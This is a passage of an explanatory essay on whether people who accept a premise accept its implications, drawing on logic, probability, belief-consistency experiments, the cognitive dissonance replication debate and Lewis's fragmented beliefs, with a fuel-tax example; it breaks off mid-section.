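# Do people who accept a premise go on to accept its unwelcome implications?

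## What accepting a premise commits a person to

People often agree that a problem is serious but reject the unwelcome remedy that seems to follow. Philosophers have asked whether this is a mistake in reasoning, and psychologists have asked how it happens. Here, a *premise* is a claim a person already accepts, such as "this problem is serious". An *implication* is a further claim or action that the premise supports, almost always together with other claims.

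*Fighting Climate Change* (Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 40,680 people in 20 countries during 2021 and 2022. In every country, roughly three-quarters or more agreed that climate change is an important problem, but in the high-income countries only about 37 percent supported a tax on fossil fuels. Not everyone else opposed it, since around a third of respondents typically neither supported nor opposed a given policy. Still, subtracting one figure from the other shows that more than a third of people in those countries thought climate change was an important problem but did not support the tax.

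Take one of the firmer ones, a driver who says that climate change is serious and intends to vote against a higher fuel tax. A campaigner points out the tension. The driver has four responses available:

1. Accept the implication, and come round to the tax.
2. Give up the premise, and decide that climate change is less serious than it seemed.
3. Deny a *linking premise*, meaning an extra claim needed to get from the premise to the implication. "It's serious, but this tax won't change anything" is a denial of this kind.
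4. Leave everything standing: keep the premise, the links and the opposition to the tax, and carry on.

A pollster who asks only about the problem and the tax cannot tell the third response from the fourth, because both drivers tick "serious" and "oppose". One driver has a coherent position, though it may be mistaken, and the other doesn't. Much of the disagreement about whether the public is inconsistent is about which of these two kinds of people the pollster has found.

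### Why logic does not pick the response

Suppose the campaigner and the driver both accept the conditional "if climate change is serious, we should tax fuel". The campaigner believes that climate change is serious and concludes that we should tax fuel. This is *modus ponens* (p; if p then q; therefore q). The driver can start from the belief that we shouldn't tax fuel and conclude that climate change isn't serious. This is *modus tollens* (if p then q; not q; therefore not p). Both arguments are valid. Logic rules out only that the premise and the conditional are both true while the conclusion is false.

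The philosopher Gilbert Harman (1984) argued in *Logic and Reasoning* that reasoning is a procedure for revising beliefs, which can involve dropping old beliefs as well as adding new ones. Modus ponens is a rule about which claims follow from which, so it doesn't settle what a person should believe. Someone who believes p, and believes that if p then q, may find q absurd given everything else they know. It is then sensible to drop p or the conditional. Harman also argued against drawing every conclusion, because minds are finite and most implications of what we believe are useless clutter.

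The campaigner's line, "you accept the premise, so you must accept the conclusion", is too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* gives John Broome's objection. Every claim implies itself, so if people ought to believe whatever their beliefs imply, they ought to believe whatever they already believe, however carelessly they came to believe it. The philosopher Hartry Field has defended a weaker rule that withstands this objection better: people ought not to believe the premises of a valid argument while failing to believe its conclusion. The driver can satisfy that rule by accepting the tax, giving up the premise or denying a link in the argument.

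Harman thought it reasonable to live with a contradiction if a person sees no easy way to resolve it and has no time to look for one, as long as they keep it from affecting their other beliefs. His examples were paradoxical arguments that most people cannot resolve. The fuel tax case is much easier, so his defence seems to excuse the driver for leaving the contradiction unresolved during a busy afternoon, but not for ten years.

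Adding premises also cannot close the gap between accepting an argument's premises and accepting its conclusion. Harman discusses Lewis Carroll's story of a tortoise who accepts A and B but refuses to accept Z, which follows from them. Achilles gets the tortoise to grant that if A and B are true then Z is true, but it still refuses Z. It likewise accepts each new principle Achilles adds and continues to refuse Z. On one reading that Harman finds plausible, the tortoise lacks a readiness to draw the conclusion, and this readiness is not a premise. Whether real people resemble the tortoise is a question for psychology.

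### The claims between "serious" and "I support this tax"

Nobody gets from the seriousness of a problem to a particular tax in one step. Written out, the campaigner's argument looks something like this:

1. Climate change is a serious problem.
2. This tax would cut emissions by enough to matter.
3. The tax would be fair, in particular to people with little money.
4. Other people, and other countries, would do their part.
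5. The benefit would outweigh the cost.
6. So I should support this tax.

(To be strictly valid, the argument needs one more line saying that people should support any measure that meets these conditions.) The driver has accepted line 1. Lines 2 to 5 are the linking premises. Each is a separate question, and an informed person might hesitate over any of them.

The survey suggests where people hesitate. In high-income countries, most respondents thought its three main policies would reduce emissions, but fewer than one in five expected their own household to gain financially. On line 4, respondents in many countries named other people's behaviour, especially that of the well-off, among the things that would most encourage them to change their own.

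Some of these denials rest on factual error. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues point out that a carbon tax favours people on low incomes if the revenue is returned to everyone in equal payments, but many respondents in rich countries believed the reverse. A driver who opposes such a tax out of concern for the poor is mistaken about the tax, not inconsistent, and more evidence about melting ice will not correct that mistake.

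Doubt about the links adds up faster than most people expect. Suppose the driver finds each of the four linking premises fairly likely, with a probability of 0.8, and suppose the four are independent, so that learning one is true gives no information about the others. The probability that all four are true is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

Someone who would say "probably, yes" to each of the four links, giving each a probability of 0.8, should think it more likely than not that at least one fails. Each link would need a probability of about 0.84 for the chance that all four hold to reach even odds. These calculations assume that the links are independent, which is a simplification. Whether a person believes all four or none may depend on whether they trust the government. The probability that all four hold can't exceed that of the least likely link, so it can be as high as 0.8 if the links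 tend to be true or false together. It can be as low as 0.2 if no two links would fail in the same circumstances.

### The author who expects mistakes

The same arithmetic lies behind a well-known puzzle. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who believes every statement in a carefully written book. Readers found errors in the author's earlier books, so the author sincerely admits in the preface that errors remain in this one too. The author then believes each statement and also believes that at least one of them is false. These beliefs cannot all be true together, yet the author seems perfectly sensible. If the book contains 300 independent statements, each 99 percent certain, the chance that it has no errors is about 5 percent.

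Philosophers disagree about what to make of this. Makinson first proposed, tentatively, that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the whole set is not, and admitted the unwelcome result that the author would then have to change something. Nearly fifty years later, in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, Makinson (2012) counted among the puzzle's lessons that inconsistent beliefs can be rational. Henry Kyburg had already reached a similar view in 1961 by thinking about lotteries. It's reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose but unreasonable to believe that they all will, so Kyburg rejected the principle that a person who rationally believes p and rationally believes q also rationally believes their conjunction.

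How far the preface paradox excuses the driver depends on how many beliefs are involved and how certain the driver is of each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* suggests, on Kyburg's behalf, that inconsistency is tolerable when it is spread thinly over a large body of beliefs but hard to tolerate among a few. The book's author has no idea which statement is wrong, while the driver has only five lines and could check them quickly. The paradox doesn't excuse someone who is certain of every line and still rejects the conclusion, but it largely excuses someone who finds each line merely likely, because that person's beliefs contain no contradiction.

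### A benchmark for a consistent person

If belief comes in degrees, then the useful question is how much a change in the premise ought to move the implication. Call that movement *carry-through*: the extent to which a change in the premise produces a change in the implication. Probability theory supplies a benchmark for it. Write A for the premise ("climate change is a serious problem") and B for the implication ("this tax deserves support"). Then

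P(B) = P(B|A) P(A) + P(B|not A) P(not A),

where P(B|A) is the probability of B on the supposition that A is true.

The formula builds on the work of the psychologist William McGuire, whose experiments on logical repair date from 1960. He treated belief in a conclusion as a function of belief in A and belief in "if A, then B". According to Wyer and Albarracin's *Belief formation, organization, and change* (2005), Robert Wyer and a colleague then observed that people can have other grounds for the conclusion. The formula's "not A" term accounts for these. For example, someone who is unconcerned about climate change may still like a fuel tax because it reduces traffic.

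Now some numbers. Suppose the driver thinks the tax has a 0.7 chance of deserving support if climate change is serious, and a 0.4 chance if it isn't. The driver begins undecided about the premise, at 0.5:

P(B) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.55.

Then a documentary raises P(A) all the way to 0.9:

P(B) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.67.

Consistency requires exactly this result, a change of 0.40 in the premise and 0.12 in the implication, even though the second change looks small. If the two conditional probabilities do not change, the change in B equals the change in A multiplied by the gap between those probabilities, here 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The size of the gap depends on the linking premises. It will be wide for a person who thinks the tax is effective and fair, and almost zero for a person who thinks it useless.

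| P(B given A) | P(B given not A) | P(B) when P(A) = 0.5 | P(B) when P(A) = 0.9 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.82 | +0.32 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.67 | +0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.49 | +0.04 |

All three people in the table are consistent, so weak carry-through is not by itself evidence of irrationality. To show that someone has failed to follow their beliefs through, a researcher also needs to know that person's conditional beliefs, which most surveys don't measure.

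In low-stakes settings, people come surprisingly close to the benchmark. Wyer (1970), in *Quantitative prediction of belief and opinion change*, gave 49 undergraduates descriptions of nine hypothetical situations, each in two parts. The first part made an event A seem unlikely, and the second made it seem more likely. After each part, the students estimated the probabilities of A, of a related event B, and of various combinations. The formula accurately predicted how much their estimates of B would change. Across several such studies, Wyer and Albarracin put the typical error at about half a point on a scale from 0 to 10.

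That result is impressive, but the students had nothing at stake in the hypothetical events. The formula also uses whatever conditional beliefs people hold, so a person can pass the test even if those beliefs are silly. And people in these studies only had to estimate how likely B was. Wyer and Albarracin argue that agreement with a "should" statement can work like an estimate that the statement is true, which is why the formula can include "this tax deserves support". But agreeing with that statement is different from paying the tax.

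### Finding out whether one belief moves another

Suppose a survey finds that people who are more worried about climate change are also more likely to support the tax. This correlation alone doesn't show why. Worry may lead people to support the tax, which would be carry-through. But people who dislike the tax may instead talk themselves out of worrying, or something else, such as party loyalty, could produce both opinions without either affecting the other.

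The strongest correlation is also the hardest to interpret. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 (1 would be a perfect match) between calling a climate policy fair and supporting it. Judging a policy fair may lead people to support it, or people may call a policy unfair because they already oppose it, a possibility the researchers raise themselves. They tested this in an additional survey of 1,000 Americans by paying some respondents for correct answers, and the correlations between beliefs about the policies and support for them barely changed. This is evidence against people knowingly giving convenient answers, but weaker evidence on whether they have sincerely come to believe what suits them.

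The standard remedy is *random assignment*, in which chance decides who receives a message. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in party, income, temperament and everything else, so any later difference larger than luck would produce must come from the message. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to watch a video about the effects of climate change, one about how three climate policies work, both, or neither. The policy video clearly raised support for the policies, while the video about effects hardly did. This is roughly what the benchmark predicts for an audience that already accepts the premise but doubts the links from it to the policies.

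An experiment that uses a video to change a belief randomly assigns only the video. A film about floods may change a viewer's estimate of the danger, but also their mood or their trust in scientists, and any of these might affect whether they accept the implication. Careful experimenters therefore measure acceptance of both the premise and the implication, to check that acceptance of the premise changed.

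They also use *preregistration*, which means filing a public record, before seeing the results, of what they will measure and how they will analyse it. Without that record, it is easy to try twenty analyses and report only the one that came out well. Researchers can still change their plan, but readers can see that they did. In the climate survey, for example, the team had registered the amount each person donated as one outcome. In one analysis they switched to whether the person donated at all, and they disclosed the switch along with the original result.

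Experiments use different scales, so researchers often convert their results to an *effect size*, written *d*. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary around the average. If support for a tax averages 54 out of 100 among people who saw a message and 50 among people who didn't, and the standard deviation is 20, then *d* = 0.2, which is conventionally considered small. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about 58 percent of those who saw the message would score above the average of those who didn't.

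We should expect small effects under this benchmark. A short message is unlikely to raise anyone's belief in the premise by 0.40. If it raises that belief by 0.05, then with the driver's conditional beliefs, belief in the implication rises by 0.015. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 0.25, the effect size is d = 0.06. An experimenter would need roughly 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect with the usual statistical test. With 200 in each group, the most likely result is no detectable change in support for the tax, even if every participant has reasoned consistently.

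## Whether people notice and repair inconsistent beliefs

The benchmark describes how a consistent person's beliefs would change. Real people don't calculate P(B) before they answer a survey, so when their beliefs do fit together, a less formal process must be responsible. The obvious explanation is that people notice a conflict between two beliefs, dislike it and change one of the beliefs. If so, the campaigner only has to get the driver to think about "climate change is serious" and "I oppose the tax" at the same time.

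There is decent evidence that people notice when their beliefs are inconsistent. The evidence that the resulting discomfort then pushes them to change their minds is much weaker than its fame suggests.

### The Socratic effect

William McGuire's 1960 study is the classic demonstration that people make their beliefs more consistent without being told to. McGuire wrote sets of three statements that formed syllogisms and scattered them through a questionnaire. In one set, the premises were roughly that the city will ban any pastime that seriously endangers health and that pollution is making it seriously dangerous to swim at the local beaches, and the conclusion was that the city will ban swimming at the local beaches. People rated how probable each statement was. When they rated the statements again in a later session, their ratings were more consistent. McGuire called this the *Socratic effect*,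 after Socrates' habit of asking questions until people corrected themselves.

McGuire also found wishful thinking, meaning that people tended to rate an outcome as more probable if they wanted it to happen. Someone who loved the beach could accept that the city bans dangerous pastimes and that swimming had become dangerous, yet still think a swimming ban unlikely. The driver has a similar reason to resist the campaigner's conclusion, and has more money at stake.

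People's answers might be more consistent the second time even if they haven't repaired their beliefs. For example, they may take more care with a questionnaire they have seen before. Rosen and Wyer tested rival explanations in a 1972 experiment with 108 participants and reported further evidence for the effect.

In a later memory experiment, reported in *Effects of reporting beliefs in syllogistically related propositions* (Loken and Weyer, 1983), 160 undergraduates filled in a questionnaire containing statements of the form "X implies Y". Sometimes it included "A implies B" and "B implies C" but left out "A implies C". When the students were later asked which statements they had seen, they were much more likely to say they had seen a missing statement if they had rated the others in its set.

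The students may have been grouping statements that seemed to belong together, rather than deducing the missing conclusion as they filled in the form. The same thing happened when the missing statement was a premise, and a premise doesn't follow from the rest of its syllogism. For example, if all whales are mammals and all whales live in the sea, it doesn't follow that all mammals live in the sea. Grouping is looser than deduction, but it would still help the students spot a clash between statements.

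### Do whales have hair?

It is hard to show that a person holds inconsistent beliefs at the same time. A well-known study found that people who believe Princess Diana was murdered are also more likely to believe that she faked her death. Later researchers showed that the correlation came almost entirely from people who reject both theories, not from people who believe both. Sommer and Lombrozo (2025) give this example in *Do Whales Have Hair?* and say they know of no earlier systematic demonstration of such inconsistency.

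Researchers asked each of 500 American adults three related questions from one of four sets. In one set, the first question was whether whales have hair, the second was whether whales are mammals, and the third was whether every mammal has hair.

Some people saw the questions in this order, which Sommer and Lombrozo call opaque. A person can say that whales don't have hair without thinking about mammals, then contradict that answer by saying "yes" to the next two questions. Other people saw the questions in reverse, which Sommer and Lombrozo call transparent. These people had just said that all mammals have hair and that whales are mammals when they were asked whether whales have hair.

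In the opaque order, 20.5 percent of people gave inconsistent answers, compared with 8 percent in the transparent order. Both groups could answer "I don't know", and Sommer and Lombrozo never counted a set of answers as inconsistent if it included that response. Even in the transparent order, only 39 percent of people gave answers that were both consistent and correct, compared with 27 percent in the opaque order.

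Sommer and Lombrozo then showed people all three of their answers together and asked whether they wanted to change any. In the opaque group, 23 percent did, compared with 10.7 percent in the transparent group. The odds of wanting a change were about seven times as high for people whose answers clashed as for people whose answers didn't. Of the 83 people who wanted a change, about 70 percent chose to change an answer that caused an inconsistency.

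Participants didn't have to say what their new answers would be, though, so the experiment shows that they wanted to repair the inconsistency but not how they would have done it. Someone who has said that whales are hairless mammals and that all mammals have hair could decide that whales have hair, that whales aren't mammals, or that some mammals are hairless. This matters to campaigners because a driver who cares about the climate could become consistent by caring less about it.

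People might also give answers that look inconsistent because they understood a question differently the second time they saw it. Sommer and Lombrozo's second experiment, with 274 people, compared questions like the whale set with questions that invite such a shift, such as whether all ducks lay eggs, whether male ducks lay eggs, and whether male ducks are ducks. Someone who answers "yes, no, yes" probably took the first question to be about kinds of duck and has no false beliefs about male ducks.

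On the duck-type questions, 37.7 percent of people gave inconsistent answers, compared with 21.9 percent on the whale-type questions. The researchers asked people why they had or hadn't revised their answers. Among those who had been inconsistent on the duck-type questions, 8 percent blamed their own answers and 87 percent blamed how they had read the question. For the whale-type questions, 42 percent blamed their own answers and 56 percent blamed how they had read the question.

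A good part of the apparent inconsistency may have been misunderstanding, even in the whale sets. Sommer and Lombrozo's strict estimate, 8 percent of the sample, counts only people who gave inconsistent answers, wanted to revise them and said the answers themselves were at fault. They call this highly conservative, which is fair, because it leaves out everyone who was inconsistent but wouldn't admit it. But the researchers wrote these questions to trip people up, so neither 8 percent nor 21.9 percent is an estimate of how much inconsistency there is in an ordinary person's beliefs.

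### Why nobody checks everything

Sommer and Lombrozo, following a 2023 proposal by Sommer and two colleagues, argue that we should expect inconsistent beliefs by default, because nobody can check all of their beliefs against each other. On their view, people correct only the inconsistencies among beliefs they happen to have in mind at the same time. Psychologists have often instead treated inconsistency as needing explanation, and have proposed that people are motivated to protect favourite beliefs, or that the mind stores beliefs in separate compartments (fragmentation).

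Checking beliefs for contradictions quickly becomes unmanageable, as the whale set shows. Any two of the answers "whales are mammals", "all mammals have hair" and "whales have no hair" are compatible, so a person can notice the contradiction only by considering all three. Someone with only 300 beliefs would have about 4.5 million such trios to check. The campaigner's argument for the fuel tax has five premises and a conclusion, so the driver would need to hold six claims in mind to see whether they conflict.

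This is encouraging for the campaigner, because some people who accept a premise and reject its implication may have no deep resistance to it and may just never have considered the two together. But the questions were about facts that few people mind being wrong about, such as whether whales have hair. The participants had no money, habit or political loyalty tied up in the answers, and they could fix a mistake by clicking on a different one. Their willingness to repair beliefs under those conditions is weak evidence that people would repair a belief when doing so would cost them £200 a year in petrol.

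### Discomfort as a reason to change

Leon Festinger developed the most famous theory of what happens when something is at stake. In 1957 he proposed that people who notice a conflict among their beliefs, or between their beliefs and their actions, feel an unpleasant tension, which he called *cognitive dissonance*, and try to get rid of it. They might change a belief, change what they do, decide that the matter isn't important, or decide that somebody else was responsible.

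Researchers have mostly tested the theory by *induced compliance*, which means getting people to act against their own opinion and then seeing whether the opinion shifts. In the early experiments, people did this for a small or a large reward. Festinger predicted that the small reward would change more minds, because a large one gives people a good excuse for the behaviour. People given a small reward lack that excuse and can relieve the tension only by coming to agree with what they did. Later experimenters instead varied whether people were simply told to do it or agreed freely, since being told to is also an excuse.

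Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper ran a typical experiment of this kind in 1983 with 30 students who opposed an alcohol ban on campus. Those who freely agreed to argue for the ban became much more favourable to it than those who had to argue for it. The effect size was *d* = 2.40, which would put almost everyone in the first group above the average of the second, though each group had only ten people.

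Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated a modified version of that experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 students and preregistered their methods and main analyses. In most laboratories it went like this:

1. At least a week beforehand, students rate on a scale from 1 to 9 how far they agree that their university should raise tuition fees.
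2. In the laboratory they do an unrelated task. They then read that a university committee is considering a substantial fee increase, already has enough arguments against it and now needs arguments in favour.
3. Each student calls the experimenter over. In the low-choice group, the experimenter tells the student to begin. In the high-choice group, the experimenter says that taking part is completely voluntary, asks whether the student is willing, and hands over a consent form to sign.
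4. The student has up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs in favour of higher fees.
5. The student rates the fee increase again.

A third group also had a free choice, but suggested other topics for future committees to look into. These students had done nothing that conflicted with their opinions, so they showed how much ratings change without any inconsistency.

| | Argued for higher fees, high choice | Argued for higher fees, low choice | Wrote about other topics, high choice |
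|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for higher fees afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since the earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The first row shows that students in the high-choice groups felt freer to refuse. According to the theory, students who freely chose to argue for higher fees should have ended up more favourable to them than students who had to, but the two groups barely differed (*d* = −0.03). The result was the same when Vaidis and colleagues left out students who had ignored the instructions, and when they used four questions about fees instead of one.

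Both groups who argued for higher fees ended up a little more favourable to them than the group who wrote about something else (*d* = 0.26 for the high-choice group). They also felt more conflicted. This fits the part of Festinger's theory in which inconsistency is unpleasant, and Vaidis and colleagues suggest that inconsistency itself may matter more than freedom of choice.

The theory also requires that discomfort cause the change of opinion, but Vaidis and colleagues found no sign of this. Among students who freely argued for higher fees, those who felt more uncomfortable were *less* favourable to the increase afterwards, perhaps because the fiercest opponents hated the task and did not change their minds.

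A simpler explanation is that the students talked themselves round. Anyone who spends five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees may find one or two of them rather good, with no need for inner tension. Vaidis and colleagues say that their experiment can't rule this out. (A related theory holds that people infer their opinions from watching what they do.)

The students were still firmly against the fee increase after writing arguments for it that they believed a committee would read. They scored 2.6 on a scale where 5 is neutral.

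### The argument over the replication

Defenders of the theory reasonably objected that the low-choice group may have felt dissonance too. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones pointed out that students in this group rated their freedom at about the middle of the scale, higher than in most earlier studies. If they felt fairly free, the experiment may have compared two groups that both experienced dissonance. Pauer and colleagues suggested that students now see so many consent forms that they assume they can always refuse. They also reanalysed the data and found that among students who argued for higher fees, those who felt freer became more favourable to higher fees.

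In their reply, *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) accepted that felt freedom was unusually high, but they found nine earlier studies that had reported support for the theory even though their low-choice groups had felt freer still. It's awkward to count high felt freedom against an experiment only when the experiment fails. The reanalysis relies on how free students felt, which wasn't randomly assigned. A student with strong views on fees might feel pushed into writing the essay and also be hard to persuade, which would produce the same pattern without any dissonance. The objection still has some force, because the researchers gave one group more choice than the other but can't show that the low-choice group had little.

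Other objections were weaker. Masks and distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic may have put people on edge, so that they blamed their tension on the virus. The essays may have been too long, or the unrelated task at the start may have made fees seem unimportant. Sleegers and colleagues wondered whether anyone would have mentioned these problems if the experiment had succeeded. They make a better point about the unrelated task, which is that people are nearly always in the middle of something, such as washing up or feeding a baby. If a short task beforehand is enough to prevent dissonance, then dissonance can't have much influence outside a laboratory.

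In a third commentary, Cyrus-Lai, Tierney and Uhlmann considered what to conclude when a classic finding fails to replicate, and they offered the defenders little support. Large replication projects usually find that results vary little between laboratories and that eminent researchers are no better than others at reproducing an effect. This weakens the common explanation that a failed replication was done in the wrong setting or by inexpert researchers. In this case, several of the laboratories had already run dissonance experiments successfully.

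Sleegers and colleagues don't think they have refuted dissonance theory, because they tested only one of the procedures used to support it. But they worry about the quality of the earlier evidence. They collected 104 studies, going back more than fifty years, that varied how much choice people had about writing an essay against their own views. The median group size was 13.5 people, and none of the studies was preregistered. An experiment needs 86 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology (*d* = 0.43). With 14, the chance is about one in five. If the true effect were of typical size, most of these studies should have failed to detect it, so the scarcity of null results suggests that many went unpublished.

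Dissonance theory also fits too many outcomes. It counts a change of opinion as reducing dissonance, but if people don't change their opinion, perhaps they decided that the issue was trivial, blamed the experimenter, or put their tension down to something else. Sleegers and colleagues warn that allowing so many explanations could make the theory impossible to test. It also makes the theory a poor guide to whether people will accept what their beliefs imply. A driver who feels awkward about opposing the fuel tax might come to support it, decide that the experts are exaggerating, or change the subject, and the theory doesn't predict which.

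### The flood that didn't come

Many people know about dissonance from *When Prophecy Fails*, the 1956 book in which Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group of believers in flying saucers. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, said that extraterrestrials had warned her of a great flood on December 21, 1954, and would rescue her followers before it. The three psychologists and their paid observers joined the group under false pretences. Neither the saucer nor the flood came. Early that morning, Martin announced a new message that God had spared the world because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, the believers then kept their faith and began seeking converts, although they had previously avoided publicity.

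The University of Michigan holds Festinger's papers, which became open to researchers in early 2025, according to an article on the history site Bunk. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used them to check the story and found most of it inaccurate.

The group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. Charles Laughead, a doctor and Martin's most important follower, had written to publishers to announce the prophecy. The book says none of them printed it, but a magazine called *Roundhouse* did in September. The group also hoped to publish a book of Martin's teachings. Three days before the flood was due, Riecken himself noted "a great deal of proselytizing".

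The psychologists also seem to have judged similar behavior differently before and after a disappointment. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a cemetery plot salesman who came to the door. The book treats this as a curiosity from a quiet period. On December 18, after the saucers had failed to arrive when expected, Martin lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the book presents the visit as an example of the new missionary zeal.

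Worse, the observers influenced the group they were studying. The group took Riecken for a figure of spiritual importance and called him Brother Henry. On the night itself, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain the missing saucers, walked out and told Laughead he was losing his faith. Riecken begged for help, and Laughead tried to comfort him with a speech about everything he himself had given up for the cause. That was the context for his line "I can't afford to doubt", which sounds like a statement of dissonance theory. Riecken then went back inside and declared that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and began to write, producing the message about the world being spared. Another observer, Liz Williams, invented a prophetic dream about a flood and faked messages from space.

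The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Kelly found no trace of the prophecy in the 24 volumes of her later teachings. Kelly grants that the group kept to the new message for some days, and also found no record that Laughead or his wife Lillian ever formally recanted. Other researchers who studied failed prophecies in a Pentecostal group in the 1960s and a Baha'i group in the 1980s didn't see the burst of recruiting that the book describes. Scholars may also have overestimated how often belief survives a failed prophecy, because sects that last are easier to find than sects that dissolve.

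Kelly says that Martin recanted, but this slightly oversimplifies what she did. By saying she had never really expected a physical spaceship, she revised the prediction rather than admitting it was wrong. The historian Aaron Gulyas made a similar point in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, saying that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after 1954, even as the prophecy faded from attention. Gulyas also thinks the study's flaws weaken the idea of dissonance less than Kelly supposes.

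Kelly and Gulyas are partly talking about different beliefs. Martin's followers had accepted that extraterrestrials spoke through her, and also that the messages meant a flood would come on a particular day. When the day passed without a flood, logic required them to give up at least one of these beliefs. Martin and the Laugheads still believed in the extraterrestrials but gave up the date. By rejecting the premise that linked the messages to the date, they could accept that no flood had come and change little else in their view of the world. People often do this with other beliefs too. But this case can't show whether discomfort was the reason, because it involved only a handful of believers, and the psychologists studying them steered them at the crucial moment.

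### Making people notice their own hypocrisy

In induced compliance, the experimenter asks people to act against their opinions. *Hypocrisy induction* is better suited to studying people who already hold the right opinion but don't act on it. The experimenter asks them to speak publicly in favour of something they already believe in, such as saving water or practising safe sex, and then to recall times when they failed to do it themselves.

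Jeff Stone and several colleagues published the best-known example in 1994. Some sexually active students recorded a talk encouraging younger people to use condoms and also recalled times when they hadn't used one themselves. Others did only one of these things, or neither. All the students then had a chance to buy condoms, and those who had done both were more likely to buy some than those in the other groups.

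The procedure is clever because each half removes a way to avoid the conflict. A student who has just told a camera that condoms save lives will find it hard to decide a few minutes later that they don't matter. Recalling the lapses makes the conflicting behaviour obvious, much as the transparent order did with the whale. The easiest remaining option is to behave differently. Our driver usually has more ways to avoid the conflict, because nobody has asked the driver to make a speech about the climate, and the driver can still answer that "this tax won't work".

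A 2019 meta-analysis of such experiments by Daniel Priolo and colleagues found that, on average, inducing hypocrisy does shift people's intentions and behaviour. This is less reassuring because pooling small studies can't correct for unpublished failures, and induced compliance once had the same kind of support. Vaidis and colleagues report that two earlier meta-analyses of that procedure put its average effect at *d* = 0.81 and *d* = 0.51.

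Even if the condom study's results are taken at face value, the students had to do little. They could buy condoms on the spot, minutes after talking about them, and buying condoms is much easier than remembering to use one every time.

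## Compartmentalization, and how it differs from weakness of will

The students who bought condoms after recalling their own lapses already knew what their principles implied, but they hadn't been thinking about the principles and the lapses at the same time. This is usually called *compartmentalization*, which means holding beliefs that conflict, or that jointly imply something, without considering them together. A driver who worries about the climate while reading the news and about petrol prices at the pump, but never thinks about both at once, is compartmentalizing.

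To count as a compartmentalizer, the driver has to hold each belief sincerely and be able to see the connection once somebody points it out. Several other failings look the same on a survey, including ignorance of the implication. *Fragmented Models of Belief* (Egan, 2021) uses a friend's story to distinguish ignorance from failing to use what one knows. When a thunderstorm cut the power during a film at home, the friend went upstairs to check email on the computer, flipped the switch and felt foolish when nothing happened. The friend knew that computers need electricity and that a power cut affects the whole house. Someone who hadn't known this would have had no reason to be embarrassed.

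The driver might also be insincere, and call climate change serious only because that seems the respectable answer. Or the driver might be self-deceived, having half noticed the argument's conclusion and avoided thinking about it. Compartmentalization doesn't require a motive to avoid the conclusion. The driver might also suffer from *weakness of will*, which philosophers also call *akrasia* and which means acting against one's own judgement of what is best. The weak-willed driver concludes that the tax deserves support but votes against it because petrol is expensive.

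A pollster could start to tell these drivers apart by spelling out the whole argument and watching what each one does.

| The driver's condition | Likely reaction to hearing the argument spelled out |
|---|---|
| Ignorance of the implication | Learns something new, and may come round to the tax |
| Insincere agreement | Stops pretending to care, or finds another polite answer |
| Self-deception | Hunts for a flaw, or changes the subject |
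| Compartmentalization | Recognises the conflict and revises something |
| Weakness of will | Agrees with every word and still votes against the tax |

### A street and a railway in Princeton

The standard example of compartmentalization comes from the philosopher David Lewis's own life. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), he recalled that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. The three beliefs couldn't all be true, because if the first two were, the street and the railway would be at least 50 degrees apart (90 − 20 − 20).

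Lewis's explanation was that his beliefs had split into overlapping *fragments*, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. One contained his belief about the street's direction, another contained his belief about the railway's, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. No fragment contained all three, so he never believed the contradiction itself. Egan imagines someone like this being asked the way north. On Nassau Street he points across the street, and on the train he points along the tracks. Each answer makes sense given what he is thinking about at the time.

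When Lewis considered these beliefs together, he immediately changed his mind and concluded that the street and the railway both run roughly northeast–southwest. He had been right that they were parallel but wrong about both directions. He had nothing to gain from the muddle, so the example shows that a clever person can hold conflicting beliefs without any wish to protect one of them.

Lewis also concluded that a person can believe p in one fragment and q in another without believing "p and q" in any. Kyburg's lottery had already cast doubt on the principle that anyone who believes p and believes q should also believe "p and q", because small doubts add up. Lewis's case raised a different problem, since he never had the beliefs in mind together. He noted that an inference from a single premise is safe, because one premise can't be split between two fragments. The campaigner's argument for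 the fuel tax has five premises, which may be in different fragments.

### How a divided mind could miss an implication

Philosophers often treat a person's beliefs as a single map that guides everything the person does. In one common version, the map consists of every possibility the person hasn't ruled out. A driver who believes that climate change is serious has ruled out every possibility in which it isn't. If the driver also believes "if it's serious, we should tax fuel", they have ruled out every possibility in which it is serious and we shouldn't tax fuel. We should tax fuel in all the possibilities that remain, so the driver must already believe that we should. A person with this kind of map would already believe everything their beliefs imply.

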